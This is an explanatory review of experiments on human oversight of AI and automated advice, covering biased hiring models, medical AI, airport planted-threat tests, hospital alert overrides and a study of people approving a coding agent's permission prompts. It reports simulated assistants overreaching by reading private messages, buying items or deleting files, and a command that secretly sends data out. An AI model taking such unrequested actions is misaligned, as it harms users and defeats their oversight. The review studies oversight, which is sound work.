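A reviewer may recognize that advice is discriminatory and agree with it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a large experiment on this by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game that measured whether they repaid a loan. The professionals were paid according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

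Some participants decided alone. Others had advice from either a "generic" model, which took gender and nationality into account and strongly favoured men, or a "fair" model, which ignored both. The researchers told users of the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and showed them how many points it had added or subtracted for each applicant's gender.

The professionals were equally likely to follow either model, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic one. The fair model reduced bias by gender but not by nationality. The researchers conclude that the discriminatory model influenced overseers' choices, and that overseers also overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted.

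These professionals followed the AI's advice 55 percent of the time, according to a conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues. With two applicants to choose from, someone who tossed a coin would agree with the AI about half the time. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024), an earlier account from the Commission, reported that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice". They gave little weight to either model, and no less to the one with the warning. They also had a financial reason not to discount that model, since the generic models predicted performance more accurately (about 92 percent against 85 percent, though the researchers did not check this on separate data).

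An American hiring experiment points to much heavier reliance on the machine. Researchers at the University of Washington had people pick three of five candidates to interview, first with no advice and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions. The participants' choices mirrored the bias, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so their files gave participants no reason to reject the suggestions. In the European experiment, applicants differed in education, income and interview scores, which gave the professionals other grounds for choosing.

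### Overruling good advice

Reviewers also reject correct recommendations. In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, the AI was right about 90 percent of the recordings and the doctors who used it were right about 81 percent. The AI made nine correct recommendations and one wrong one, so the doctors must have rejected between 10 and 21 percent of the correct ones, depending on how often they caught the error. Even a doctor who always caught it would have had to reject fewer than 11 percent of the correct recommendations to be more accurate than the AI.

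Schlicker and colleagues suggest two ways to define successful oversight: the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than the person alone. The doctors in their study didn't meet the first definition while the AI was good, or the second after it deteriorated. They met the first in the later blocks, but only because the AI had become so poor.

Other experiments have found the same pattern. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Sánchez's more recent review, which covers only medicine and chose its studies by judgement, found that results differed by type of task. In large randomised trials, AI support helped clinicians find cancers and polyps. But in a trial of open-ended diagnosis with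 50 doctors, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Sánchez suggests that the results differed because some tasks take more effort to check, though the studies did not test this. A doctor can look again at a marked spot on an image in seconds, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

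If human reviewers add so little, one reason to keep them is that others accept the machine more readily when a human is involved. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested this on 292 students at ETH Zurich, and summarise the results in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*. The students used short profiles of strangers to predict how they had done in a maths test. They could take an estimate from a statistical model or from other people, and knew that both were equally accurate on average. They chose the model 66 percent of the time when they had to accept the estimate unchanged, and this share was 7 percentage points higher when they could adjust it.

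Their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. The students were also less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and made smaller changes when they did, although an overseer is supposed to be most useful when the machine is badly wrong. However, the accuracy loss specific to the model's estimates was not statistically significant, and students guessing strangers' test scores had no expertise to contribute. The experiment is better evidence that being allowed to intervene makes people comfortable with a machine than that intervening generally does harm.

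### Explanations

The most popular proposal for helping reviewers catch the machine's mistakes is to show them its reasons. Vaccaro and colleagues found that these explanations made no significant difference on average, and some newer results are worse.

Researchers from Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington had 228 people screen 48 proposals submitted to a competition on global health equity. According to Harvard Business School, 72 of them were experts and 156 were community volunteers. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that those who read rationales made worse decisions than those who saw only the recommendation. The rationales led them to reject promising proposals that an expert panel had favoured.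 An earlier analysis of the same experiment found that both groups with AI still did better than the group without it. Decisions were measured against the panel's judgement because nobody yet knows which proposals will work.

A rationale for a recommendation gives only one side of the argument. A reviewer who reads a fluent case for rejection, and no case against it, may well become more convinced without getting any better at telling good recommendations from bad. In signal detection terms, the reviewer's criterion for overruling the machine would rise, but sensitivity would not change.

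Other explanations are meant to expose a problem. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that in an experiment on parole decisions, explanations about fairness reduced bias in the decisions people made with an AI. The researchers invented both the recommendations and the explanations to control how biased they were, and they caution that a real system might be more or less persuasive. The Joint Research Centre's result is another reason for caution, because its participants could see the points for gender on the screen but were no less likely to follow the discriminatory model. An explanation can show a reviewer that advice is biased, but the reviewer must also object to the bias and know that overriding the advice is part of the job. The Centre's participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

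Explaining an algorithm to people and letting them practice with it does not necessarily help either. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people used an algorithm over several rounds and had an explanation of how it worked, but did not learn to disregard its poor recommendations.

### Training, warnings and incentives

Every doctor in the Qazi trial had taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Sánchez points out that the trial therefore cannot prove that training does not work, although it is sometimes taken as proof of this. It shows that the course did not make these doctors immune to the AI's mistakes. Untrained doctors might have done just as badly or far worse.

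Evidence on whether professional experience helps is mixed. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones in the mammogram study, but experience made no difference in the heart sound study. In *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026), Viñas told DHInsights that training in critical thinking has proved effective against the mistake doctors made with the invented drug. That claim concerns the general tendency to see causes where there are none, and none of these experiments tested such training on AI errors.

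Giving people a warning takes much less time than teaching them a course. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had 175 students classify 60 invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells predominated. Each sample came with an AI label, which was wrong for ten samples, all with the same proportion of dark to light cells. They told one group that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told another that 80 percent were correct, and gave a third group no figure.

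| What the students were told | Followed the wrong advice | Rejected correct advice on equally difficult samples |
|---|---:|---:|
| "20 percent wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| "80 percent correct" | 20% | 6% |
| Nothing | 29% | 5% |

The warning seems to have made students look more carefully. If it had only made them more inclined to reject everything, the last column should have risen about as sharply as the middle one fell, but it hardly moved. The evidence is modest, because the only clear statistical difference was between the first and third groups, in the second half of the samples with wrong advice. "20 percent wrong" and "80 percent correct" give students the same information, and the experiment did not establish that the wording mattered.

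People can also know that a system errs without acting on that knowledge. The students who had received no figure followed the AI's wrong advice more than any other group, yet afterwards they estimated its error rate at 22 percent, close to the true 17 percent. In a later experiment by Vicente and Matute, students given a general warning still made more errors than students who worked without AI.

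In one of three other changes they tested, Beck and colleagues made half of the workers type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. These workers rejected fewer wrong figures, but also fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy did not fall. That pattern fits workers being more reluctant to reject figures (a higher criterion) but equally able to tell correct ones from wrong ones (unchanged sensitivity).

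Half of the workers could also earn a £0.75 bonus if they were in the top tenth for accuracy, but this made no meaningful difference. They may already have been trying their best and not understood the harder tables, or a one-in-ten chance of £0.75 may have been too small an incentive. It also didn't matter whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong.

Workers' attitudes to AI in general did predict their performance, among the roughly half who had reported them in a survey a week earlier. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also made more false rejections. But the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may differ in other ways. Among the 105 doctors with the invented drug, neither attitudes to AI nor beliefs about this system's reliability affected whom they treated. The evidence for choosing sceptical reviewers comes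 from one study of online workers.

### Answering first

Another proposal is to make reviewers commit to their own answer before they see the machine's, so that they have to examine the evidence and any disagreement is obvious. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that such "cognitive forcing" can reduce overreliance on AI. Schlicker and colleagues expected to confirm this with their doctors but found no overall benefit. In the last block, where all the advice was wrong, the final answers of doctors who had answered first were 52 percent correct, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the advice straight away.

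The doctors who answered first examined the evidence, and their first answers were as accurate as before. In the last block, every change they made to agree with the AI turned a right answer into a wrong one. They therefore went wrong after examining the evidence, when they had to decide whether to keep their own answer or accept the AI's. Their confidence in their own answers fell before their trust in the system did.

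Given what the researchers had told the participants, deferring to the AI was reasonable at first. Suppose a doctor is right about 80 percent of heart sounds and believes that the AI makes independent errors and is right about 96 percent. When the two disagree, the AI should be right about six times in seven (0.96 × 0.2 against 0.04 × 0.8), so the doctor should usually defer to it. Only the number of disagreements could show that something was wrong. The doctor should expect to disagree with the AI on about two recordings in ten, but in the last block would have disagreed on eight. Software that counts disagreements would detect the excess, which a doctor who considers each case separately will not notice.

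Answering first might therefore work where reviewers have good reason to trust their own judgement, or no reason to think the machine is far better, and fail where the machine is labelled "96 percent accurate". The two results also come from different tasks and people, and 24 doctors in each group is a small sample on which to overturn earlier work. Schlicker and colleagues note that answering first may still be worth the extra time because it keeps doctors in the habit of making diagnoses themselves.

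### What the laboratory leaves out

The advice in these experiments is wrong far more often than in most real use. Errors made up 17 percent of the tissue labels, 22 percent of the message drafts and 30 percent of the later mammogram suggestions. In the diagnostic experiment, the doctors given flawed advice received it in half of their cases. With only a few dozen participants, researchers need many errors to measure how often people catch them. At an error rate of 1 percent, the 20 doctors who each checked 18 messages would have encountered fewer than four errors in total.

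This probably makes reviewers look more vigilant than they are at work, since people demand more evidence before they report something rare. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a study of recruiters, Dell'Acqua argues that people may be so much less attentive when using a very good algorithm that they get worse results than with a mediocre one. But experiments can also make reviewers look less vigilant than they are, because researchers pick errors that they expect to mislead people and may first build up trust that the system has not earned. A detection rate of 33 percent on four chosen errors in patient messages is therefore weak evidence of how often people catch the errors that a drafting tool makes by itself.

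Nobody was harmed in any of these studies. A doctor responsible for a real patient might read more carefully than one editing a fictitious message, and would have the patient's history and perhaps a colleague to ask. But that doctor might also be rushed because other patients are waiting, whereas the doctors in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes for each case and nothing else to do. The experiments remove both the help and the time pressure, and there is no general way to tell which matters more.

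Nearly all the participants also used their system for the first time and in one sitting, so we can learn little about habituation from these experiments. There is one hint that it might set in quickly. The students given no information about the tissue-sample AI followed its wrong advice more often in the second half of the task than in the first, even though the whole task with the AI was only 60 samples long.

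## Known errors slipped into the review queue

A planted-error test puts known mistakes among the ordinary items in a reviewer's queue and measures how many the reviewer catches. If the queue is real, the reviewer has their usual workload and habits, unlike participants in a laboratory.

### Fake weapons at airport checkpoints

Airport security has the longest experience with such tests, though the idea is older. Schwaninger and Wales trace it in *One year later* to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who in 1964 discussed similar suggestions for radar monitors and industrial inspectors. In 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing software that showed baggage screeners fictional guns and other threats during their shifts and recorded their responses. Many countries now require this technique, called threat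 image projection.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that the software adds a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to between 1 and 4 percent of the bags on the screen. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the software put it there. If it did, the fake item disappears and the screener examines the bag again. If it didn't, staff search the bag. If a screener doesn't press the button for a bag with a fake threat, the system records a miss.

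Airports use the scores to find weak screeners. Under European Union rules, screeners who score below a minimum must take extra training, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on their scores. The fake threats are also meant to improve detection, because people miss rare things more often and real bombs almost never appear. In simulated video surveillance, people missed about 45 percent of threats when only two occurred in two hours, and fewer when threats were repeated, according to FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013). But if planted threats make screeners more alert, their scores overstate how well they would do without them. An organisation that tests its reviewers for a month and then stops cannot assume the month's detection rate will last.

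At one European airport, Buser and colleagues compared the scores with the results of covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. They used four years of data on 728 screeners and 1.2 million fake threats. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. But screeners detected only 79 percent of the real items on average, a lower rate than for the fake ones. The scores are therefore better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats they would find.

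Fake threats may be easier to find than real ones because many look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images containing fake threats. About a third looked unrealistic, including 65 percent of those showing loose items in trays but only 8 percent of those showing bags. In some, for example, a weapon seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay on top of a purse where no attacker would leave it. Screeners may learn to look for these flaws instead of for weapons.

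Screeners may also come to recognize the images of fake threats. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, average scores rose over the four years, and the researchers could not tell whether screeners had improved or had seen the same fakes too often. As more screeners approached a perfect score, it also became harder to distinguish between them, so a moderately reliable comparison required 189 fake threats per screener at the end, up from 93 at the start.

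The system had no usable record of false alarms, because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons such as too much liquid. A screener who flagged every bag would therefore score as well as a skilled one. The instant feedback can also mislead screeners who have only ever seen fake threats. When the system reports that a suspicious object is not a fake, they may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe.

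Agencies also have to keep the test running and keep it secret. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in *Aviation Security*, its audit of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), that nearly 14 percent of airports reported no threat-projection results in 2013. TSA officials explained that they had switched the function off on new X-ray machines for an extended period because of software problems, and that older machines could not upload results automatically. GAO later noted that TSA issued new procedures in October 2016.

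TSA also found that its covert tests had probably overstated how well its screeners performed. When a contractor repeated the tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than when local staff ran them. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and one small airport had trouble finding testers its screeners would not recognise.

### A dangerous command among permission prompts

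Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user to approve each command before running it. It also has an "auto mode", in which a separate AI classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks those it rates as too risky. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a planted-error test that compared this classifier with human approval.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who worked in an environment built for the study. They knew that it was a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

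Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers rejected six that the check allowed.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
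| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added very little to the automated check. They rejected six of the 116 commands it missed, about 5 percent. If every command had needed approval from both, detection would have risen only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. People who saw only a few prompts a day might catch more of the commands the check misses, but the study did not test that.

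Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early, but about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated check performed equally well throughout.

The fall is consistent with habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people. Testers who click quickly are more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, so some of the fall may reflect who got that far. Anthropic does not report how the researchers chose when to show the dangerous command or how many testers received it late.

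Studies of other kinds of review disagree on whether detection falls over a session. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss centre for security research, describes an airport study in which busy screeners began to miss more fake threats after ten minutes. Detection fell by 2 percent at first, then more quickly. But *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that specialists reading mammograms mostly got better during a session. The paper suggests this was because they could take as long as they liked over each image and cared about finding disease.

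The overall figure of 13.6 percent is statistically solid, with a margin of error of about two percentage points, but the test set-up has weaknesses. The testers had none of their own code to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer at work, though knowing they were under evaluation should have made them more careful. Testers who didn't program might also have failed to recognize a dangerous command even after reading it. Anthropic's text calls the testers "professional testers", while a chart caption calls them "paid developers". *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), a blog post on the announcement, reproduces the second description.

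Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study cannot show whether about one tester in seven was consistently careful or all of them were careful about one time in seven. An organisation would select careful reviewers in the first case and change the task in the second.

Anthropic also had a product decision to justify, since it published the result while announcing that auto mode would become the default on several subscription plans a week later. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands or give the automated check's false-rejection rate, and the 89 percent is hard to judge without that rate. These problems don't make the low human figure implausible, but somebody who doesn't sell the product needs to replicate the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that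 a live service runs on. That advice makes sense only if people pay far more attention to a rare and important action than the testers paid to the actions they reviewed.

### A rough estimate of sensitivity

A detection rate of 13.6 percent could reflect low sensitivity or a high criterion for rejecting anything, and separating the two requires a false-rejection rate. Anthropic does not give one for the testers, but it does report that Claude Code users in general reject 3 percent of permission prompts. Nearly all of those prompts are probably harmless, so 3 percent can stand in for the missing rate:

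*d′* = *z*(13.6%) − *z*(3%) ≈ −1.10 − (−1.88) ≈ 0.8

The imaginary reviewer in the earlier table of 1,000 outputs had a *d′* of 2.3. At a *d′* of 0.8, the two bell curves overlap so much that reviewers would have to reject about 30 percent of harmless commands to catch 60 percent of dangerous ones.

The comparison is loose because the two rates come from different people doing different work. Users on their own projects may reject a harmless command because they have changed their minds or want the agent to try another approach, and some of the commands they reject are dangerous. The testers could have rejected harmless prompts more or less often than these users did, and their *d′* depends heavily on that rate. It was about 1.2 if they rejected 1 percent of harmless prompts and about 0.2 if they rejected 10 percent.

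The same gap in the data makes the decline over a session hard to interpret. If the false-rejection rate stayed at 3 percent, testers' sensitivity (*d′*) fell from about 0.9 early on to 0.2 after 50 prompts. But if that rate fell to about 0.5 percent, their sensitivity did not change, and they only became more reluctant to reject anything.

A low *d′* also doesn't prove that people can't recognise danger. Someone who approves a prompt without reading it has a sensitivity of zero on that prompt, however expert they are. Since the commands were clearly dangerous, inattention seems the more likely explanation for most of the misses, at least among testers who could read code.

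### Actions that nobody asked for

Ordinary people did much better in a study of everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through one scripted day. The assistant took 18 actions while sorting email, arranging a trip to the airport and finishing the travel plans. Eleven were necessary for the user's requests. The other seven went beyond them, which Yan calls "overreach". For example, the assistant tried to read the user's private messages, buy a $25 airport lounge pass and permanently delete an old timesheet.

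The participants used one of three arrangements:

- 34 people approved or denied every action.
- 44 people saw all 18 actions but decided on only the ten that an AI model had referred to them, which included all seven cases of overreach. The other eight went ahead automatically.
- 35 people first wrote standing rules. For each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information), they chose whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first or never do it.

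| Arrangement | Overreach blocked | Requests for approval per person |
|---|---:|---:|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| AI model refers some actions | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| Standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 |

The people who had to approve or reject every action also allowed 94.1 percent of the necessary ones, so their false-rejection rate was about 6 percent. That gives a *d′* of about 1.8, which is more reliable than the 0.8 for Anthropic's testers because both rates come from the same people on the same task.

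Standing rules did worst because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. They then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about, whereas people who were asked to approve each action let through 40 percent. A person had approved 133 of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead under standing rules. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked two cases of overreach and nothing useful, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

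The strictest people may have chosen "never", leaving more lenient people to answer the prompts, which could explain part of the higher approval rate. It cannot explain why standing rules blocked less overall, because that total includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Yan's design compares whole arrangements and does not identify the cause. After adjustment, standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points less than requiring approval for every action (confidence interval 8 to 32). The shortfall compared with having the AI model refer actions for review was less certain.

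Some of the misses may not have been mistakes. Of the 34 people who reviewed every action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that item, this group blocked 68 percent of overreach. Other approvals are harder to defend as considered choices. People with standing rules approved 24 of the 56 requests to do something they had earlier said the assistant should never do.

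Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, including those who let the most errors through. Programmers may be similarly overconfident. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent and were often highly confident while missing its silent defects.

### Why 14 percent and 60 percent can both be right

Session length explains little of the difference between the two studies. Yan's participants judged at most 18 actions, while some of Anthropic's testers had answered more than 50 prompts before they saw the dangerous command. But even the testers who saw it early caught it only 17 percent of the time.

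A greater willingness to reject explains a little more of the gap. If Anthropic's testers had rejected 6 percent of harmless prompts, as Yan's participants did, their detection rate at a *d′* of 0.8 would have been about 22 percent. Most of the gap therefore comes from how well people told good actions from bad ones, whether because the bad ones were easier to recognise or because people were looking harder.

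The overreach in Yan's study was easy to recognise because the screen described each action in plain language, such as "Read your recent bank transactions", and named the data, recipient or amount involved. Participants only had to compare the description with the task. A permission prompt in a coding agent may instead show a line of code whose effect depends on files the user has not opened.

Yan's participants also had more reason to look for errors. Supervising the assistant was their entire task, and 7 of its 18 actions (39 percent) were overreach. Anthropic's testers were trying to get programming done, and saw one dangerous command among possibly dozens of harmless ones.

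A browser game helps to separate the effect of wording from the effect of the base error rate. Its players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock, and about 34 percent of the commands are threats. In scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, the game's developer reports 409,000 decisions from over 40,000 plays. The average player caught about two-thirds of the threats, even though these were technical commands and not plain sentences, so technical wording alone doesn't push detection down to 14 percent. However, the players chose a game about spotting threats, so they knew what to look for and may have known more than most people. Their vigilance also led them to reject safe commands. For example, they blocked a routine command that clears out old build files 45 percent of the time.

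Players in the game still caught obvious dangers more often than less visible ones. They missed 12 percent of obviously destructive commands, such as one to erase the whole disk, but 35 percent of those that went beyond the agent's task, such as one to read the user's stored passwords for cloud services. The command they missed most often, approving it 65 percent of the time, ran a script with an innocent name that secretly sent data to an outside server. The script's contents were visible in the log just above the prompt.

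A higher base error rate does not always help, either. The AI model in Yan's study removed eight harmless actions from the queue, so that seven of the remaining ten were overreach, yet people who judged the shorter queue blocked no more of the overreach than those who judged all 18 actions. Once people already expect bad actions, a higher rate may add little. When people use coding agents at work, dangerous commands are rare and the user is busy with something else, so 14 percent is probably the better guide of the two.

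## Hospital records: alerts, drafts and sign-offs

Hospitals have logged doctors' responses to computer warnings for more than two decades. The logs record what doctors clicked and when during routine care, and some cover millions of decisions. For some kinds of warning, researchers have also reviewed patients' charts to judge whether the doctor's response was right.

### How a medication alert works

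When a doctor enters a prescription on a computer, the software compares it with the patient's other medicines, allergies, age and test results. If it finds a conflict, it shows an alert. The doctor can cancel or change the prescription, or override the alert and prescribe as planned, often after choosing a reason from a list. Many of these systems apply fixed rules and use no machine learning.

A careless reviewer approves most kinds of AI output because approving takes one click, but a careless doctor overrides an alert, because that is the quick way to keep the prescription as written. A high override rate can mean that doctors have stopped reading the alerts, or that they are right to dismiss them.

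Prescribers override most alerts about interactions between drugs. *Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 34 studies of these alerts and found override rates from 55 to 98 percent. In the largest study, prescribers at ten American sites overrode 91 percent of 3.1 million alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found a rate of 92 percent at a Saudi hospital in 2020.

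Some of the variation comes from how researchers count. Two of the 34 studies each cover 24,849 alerts over 36 months of outpatient care in Massachusetts, yet one reports that doctors overrode 60 percent and the other 55 percent. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reports that many doctors accepted an alert and then entered the same prescription again. It counts an identical order within 48 hours as an override, which a log of first clicks would miss.

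### Were the overrides right?

To judge whether overrides were appropriate, researchers take a sample and have pharmacists, doctors or nurses review the patients' charts against written criteria drawn from guidelines and earlier studies. For example, overriding an allergy alert may be appropriate if the patient has taken the drug before without a reaction. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29 to 100 percent.

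One of the largest audits, by Karen Nanji and colleagues, covered 157,000 alerts shown to 1,718 outpatient prescribers in the Boston area. The prescribers overrode 52 percent of the alerts, and 53 percent of those overrides were appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat*, so about one alert in four was wrongly dismissed. Poly and colleagues list the results by alert type, which vary widely. The last column multiplies the override rate by the share of overrides that were inappropriate.

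| Type of alert (outpatients) | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Alerts wrongly dismissed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Patient's allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
| Poor kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60% | 12% | 53% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 48% |
| Cheaper or preferred drug available | 85% | 57% | 37% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5% |

Prescribers overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate. Reviewers judged nearly all of the allergy overrides to be right and nearly all of the kidney overrides to be wrong, so no one could have told from the override rate alone whether the prescribers were careful.

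Nanji and colleagues also studied three years of alerts for inpatients. Doctors overrode 82 percent of allergy alerts, 68 percent of interaction alerts and 52 percent of duplicate-drug alerts. All three rates were higher than in the outpatient study, but so were the shares of overrides that were appropriate, at 97, 62 and 98 percent respectively. A hospital that tried to reduce overrides of allergy or duplicate-drug alerts would mostly discourage appropriate ones.

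The reviewers' judgements are less certain than these percentages suggest. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), Slight and colleagues examined interaction alerts from primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, in the same three years as the outpatient study. They judged 68 percent of 496 sampled overrides appropriate, compared with 12 percent in Nanji's study. Slight's sample came from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, whose overrides one might expect to be appropriate less often. Raters within each study agreed closely, so the difference probably comes from the criteria or the sampling.

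These audits also examined only overrides, not the alerts that doctors accepted. Some accepted alerts may have been wrong, so the audits allow only a minimum estimate of the false-rejection rate, the share of correct alerts that doctors rejected. On Nanji's figures, doctors wrongly dismissed 53 of every 100 interaction alerts and accepted 40. Even if all 40 were correct, doctors rejected at least 57 percent of the correct alerts (53 of 93). With the 68 percent from Slight and colleagues instead, the minimum is about 32 percent.

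Villa Zapata and colleagues cite a study in which adverse drug events followed 9.4 percent of inappropriate overrides and 4.3 percent of appropriate ones. This suggests that the reviewers' distinction reflects a real difference in risk. It also means that a doctor who wrongly dismisses an alert usually sees nothing go wrong.

### Whether doctors have alert fatigue

People often attribute high override rates to alert fatigue, the idea that too many irrelevant warnings lead doctors to ignore the important ones too. It resembles habituation, and the conditions for it exist. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, only 7.3 percent of 382 alerts were clinically relevant, though the researchers had chosen types of alerts that doctors often override.

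Researchers seldom specify how to recognise alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Only three of the reviews reported how many overrides were inappropriate. They propose measuring fatigue as a significant and sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. This would distinguish doctors worn down by alerts from those who never found them useful, but it would require auditing charts more than once.

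If doctors were dismissing alerts indiscriminately, they should override every type at a similar rate. The Boston prescribers overrode 29 percent of duplicate-drug alerts and 85 percent of those about preferred drugs, so they seem to have distinguished between types of alert but misjudged which ones mattered. Ray and colleagues argue that in such a case, making the danger clearer may help more than showing fewer alerts.

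*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* offers some evidence for alert fatigue. It covers 4,120 kidney alerts, almost half of which went to 40 prescribers. Those 40 overrode 90.5 percent of their alerts, compared with an average of 70 percent among the 544 prescribers who had received 20 or fewer. In a sample of 289 overrides, those by the most frequent overriders were slightly less often appropriate than the rest. This counts against the possibility that doctors who see many kidney alerts override more because they have more patients whose condition they know well.

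The reasons doctors give for overriding alerts do not show what they did afterwards. At the Saudi hospital, the most common reason was "will monitor as recommended", at 33 percent. The alert log records this promise, but not whether anyone ordered the blood test. Villa Zapata and colleagues worry about such answers particularly in outpatient clinics, where follow-up is limited.

### Drafted replies to patients

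Some hospitals now use language models to draft replies to messages that patients send through an online portal. The doctor reads the message and can start from the draft or write a new reply.

Doctors in the early American projects mostly ignored the drafts. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (2024) reports that those at Stanford used about 20 percent of them in the first five weeks. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, Mandal and colleagues (2025) analysed ten months of audit logs from 75 healthcare professionals in New York and found that they used 19.4 percent of the drafts. The rate rose from 12 to 20 percent as the hospital improved its instructions to the model.

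*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) reports higher use at a Dutch university hospital, where clinicians started from the draft in 58 percent of 919 replies. In more than half of those cases they then deleted nearly all of it, so only about a quarter of all replies kept a substantial part of the draft. The typical reply in that quarter contained 86 percent of the draft's words.

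Doctors can start a blank reply without looking at the draft, so a low rate of use does not prove that they read the drafts and judged them inadequate. Reading times suggest that many do look. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (2024), 122 doctors in San Diego spent longer reading messages once drafts appeared, and no less time replying. At the Dutch hospital, clinicians who kept much of the draft took a median of 53 seconds to start their reply, compared with 34 seconds for those who started from a blank reply. Those who kept much of the draft then wrote faster, so the total time was nearly the same (153 and 157 seconds).

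The Dutch times are also a reason for doubt. Clinicians took about 55 seconds to start a reply whether the draft was around 34 words long or around 100. Either they skimmed the longer drafts or they did much of their reading while editing, which did take longer for longer drafts.

In New York, the median reply took 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. The system also produced drafts for the 80 percent of messages that nobody answered. TechTarget quotes the researchers as saying that reading a message and its draft takes 135 percent longer than reading the message alone, so the drafts would have added that much time to each unanswered message if staff read them too. Drafting replies only where a doctor is likely to want one would therefore leave more time to check the drafts.

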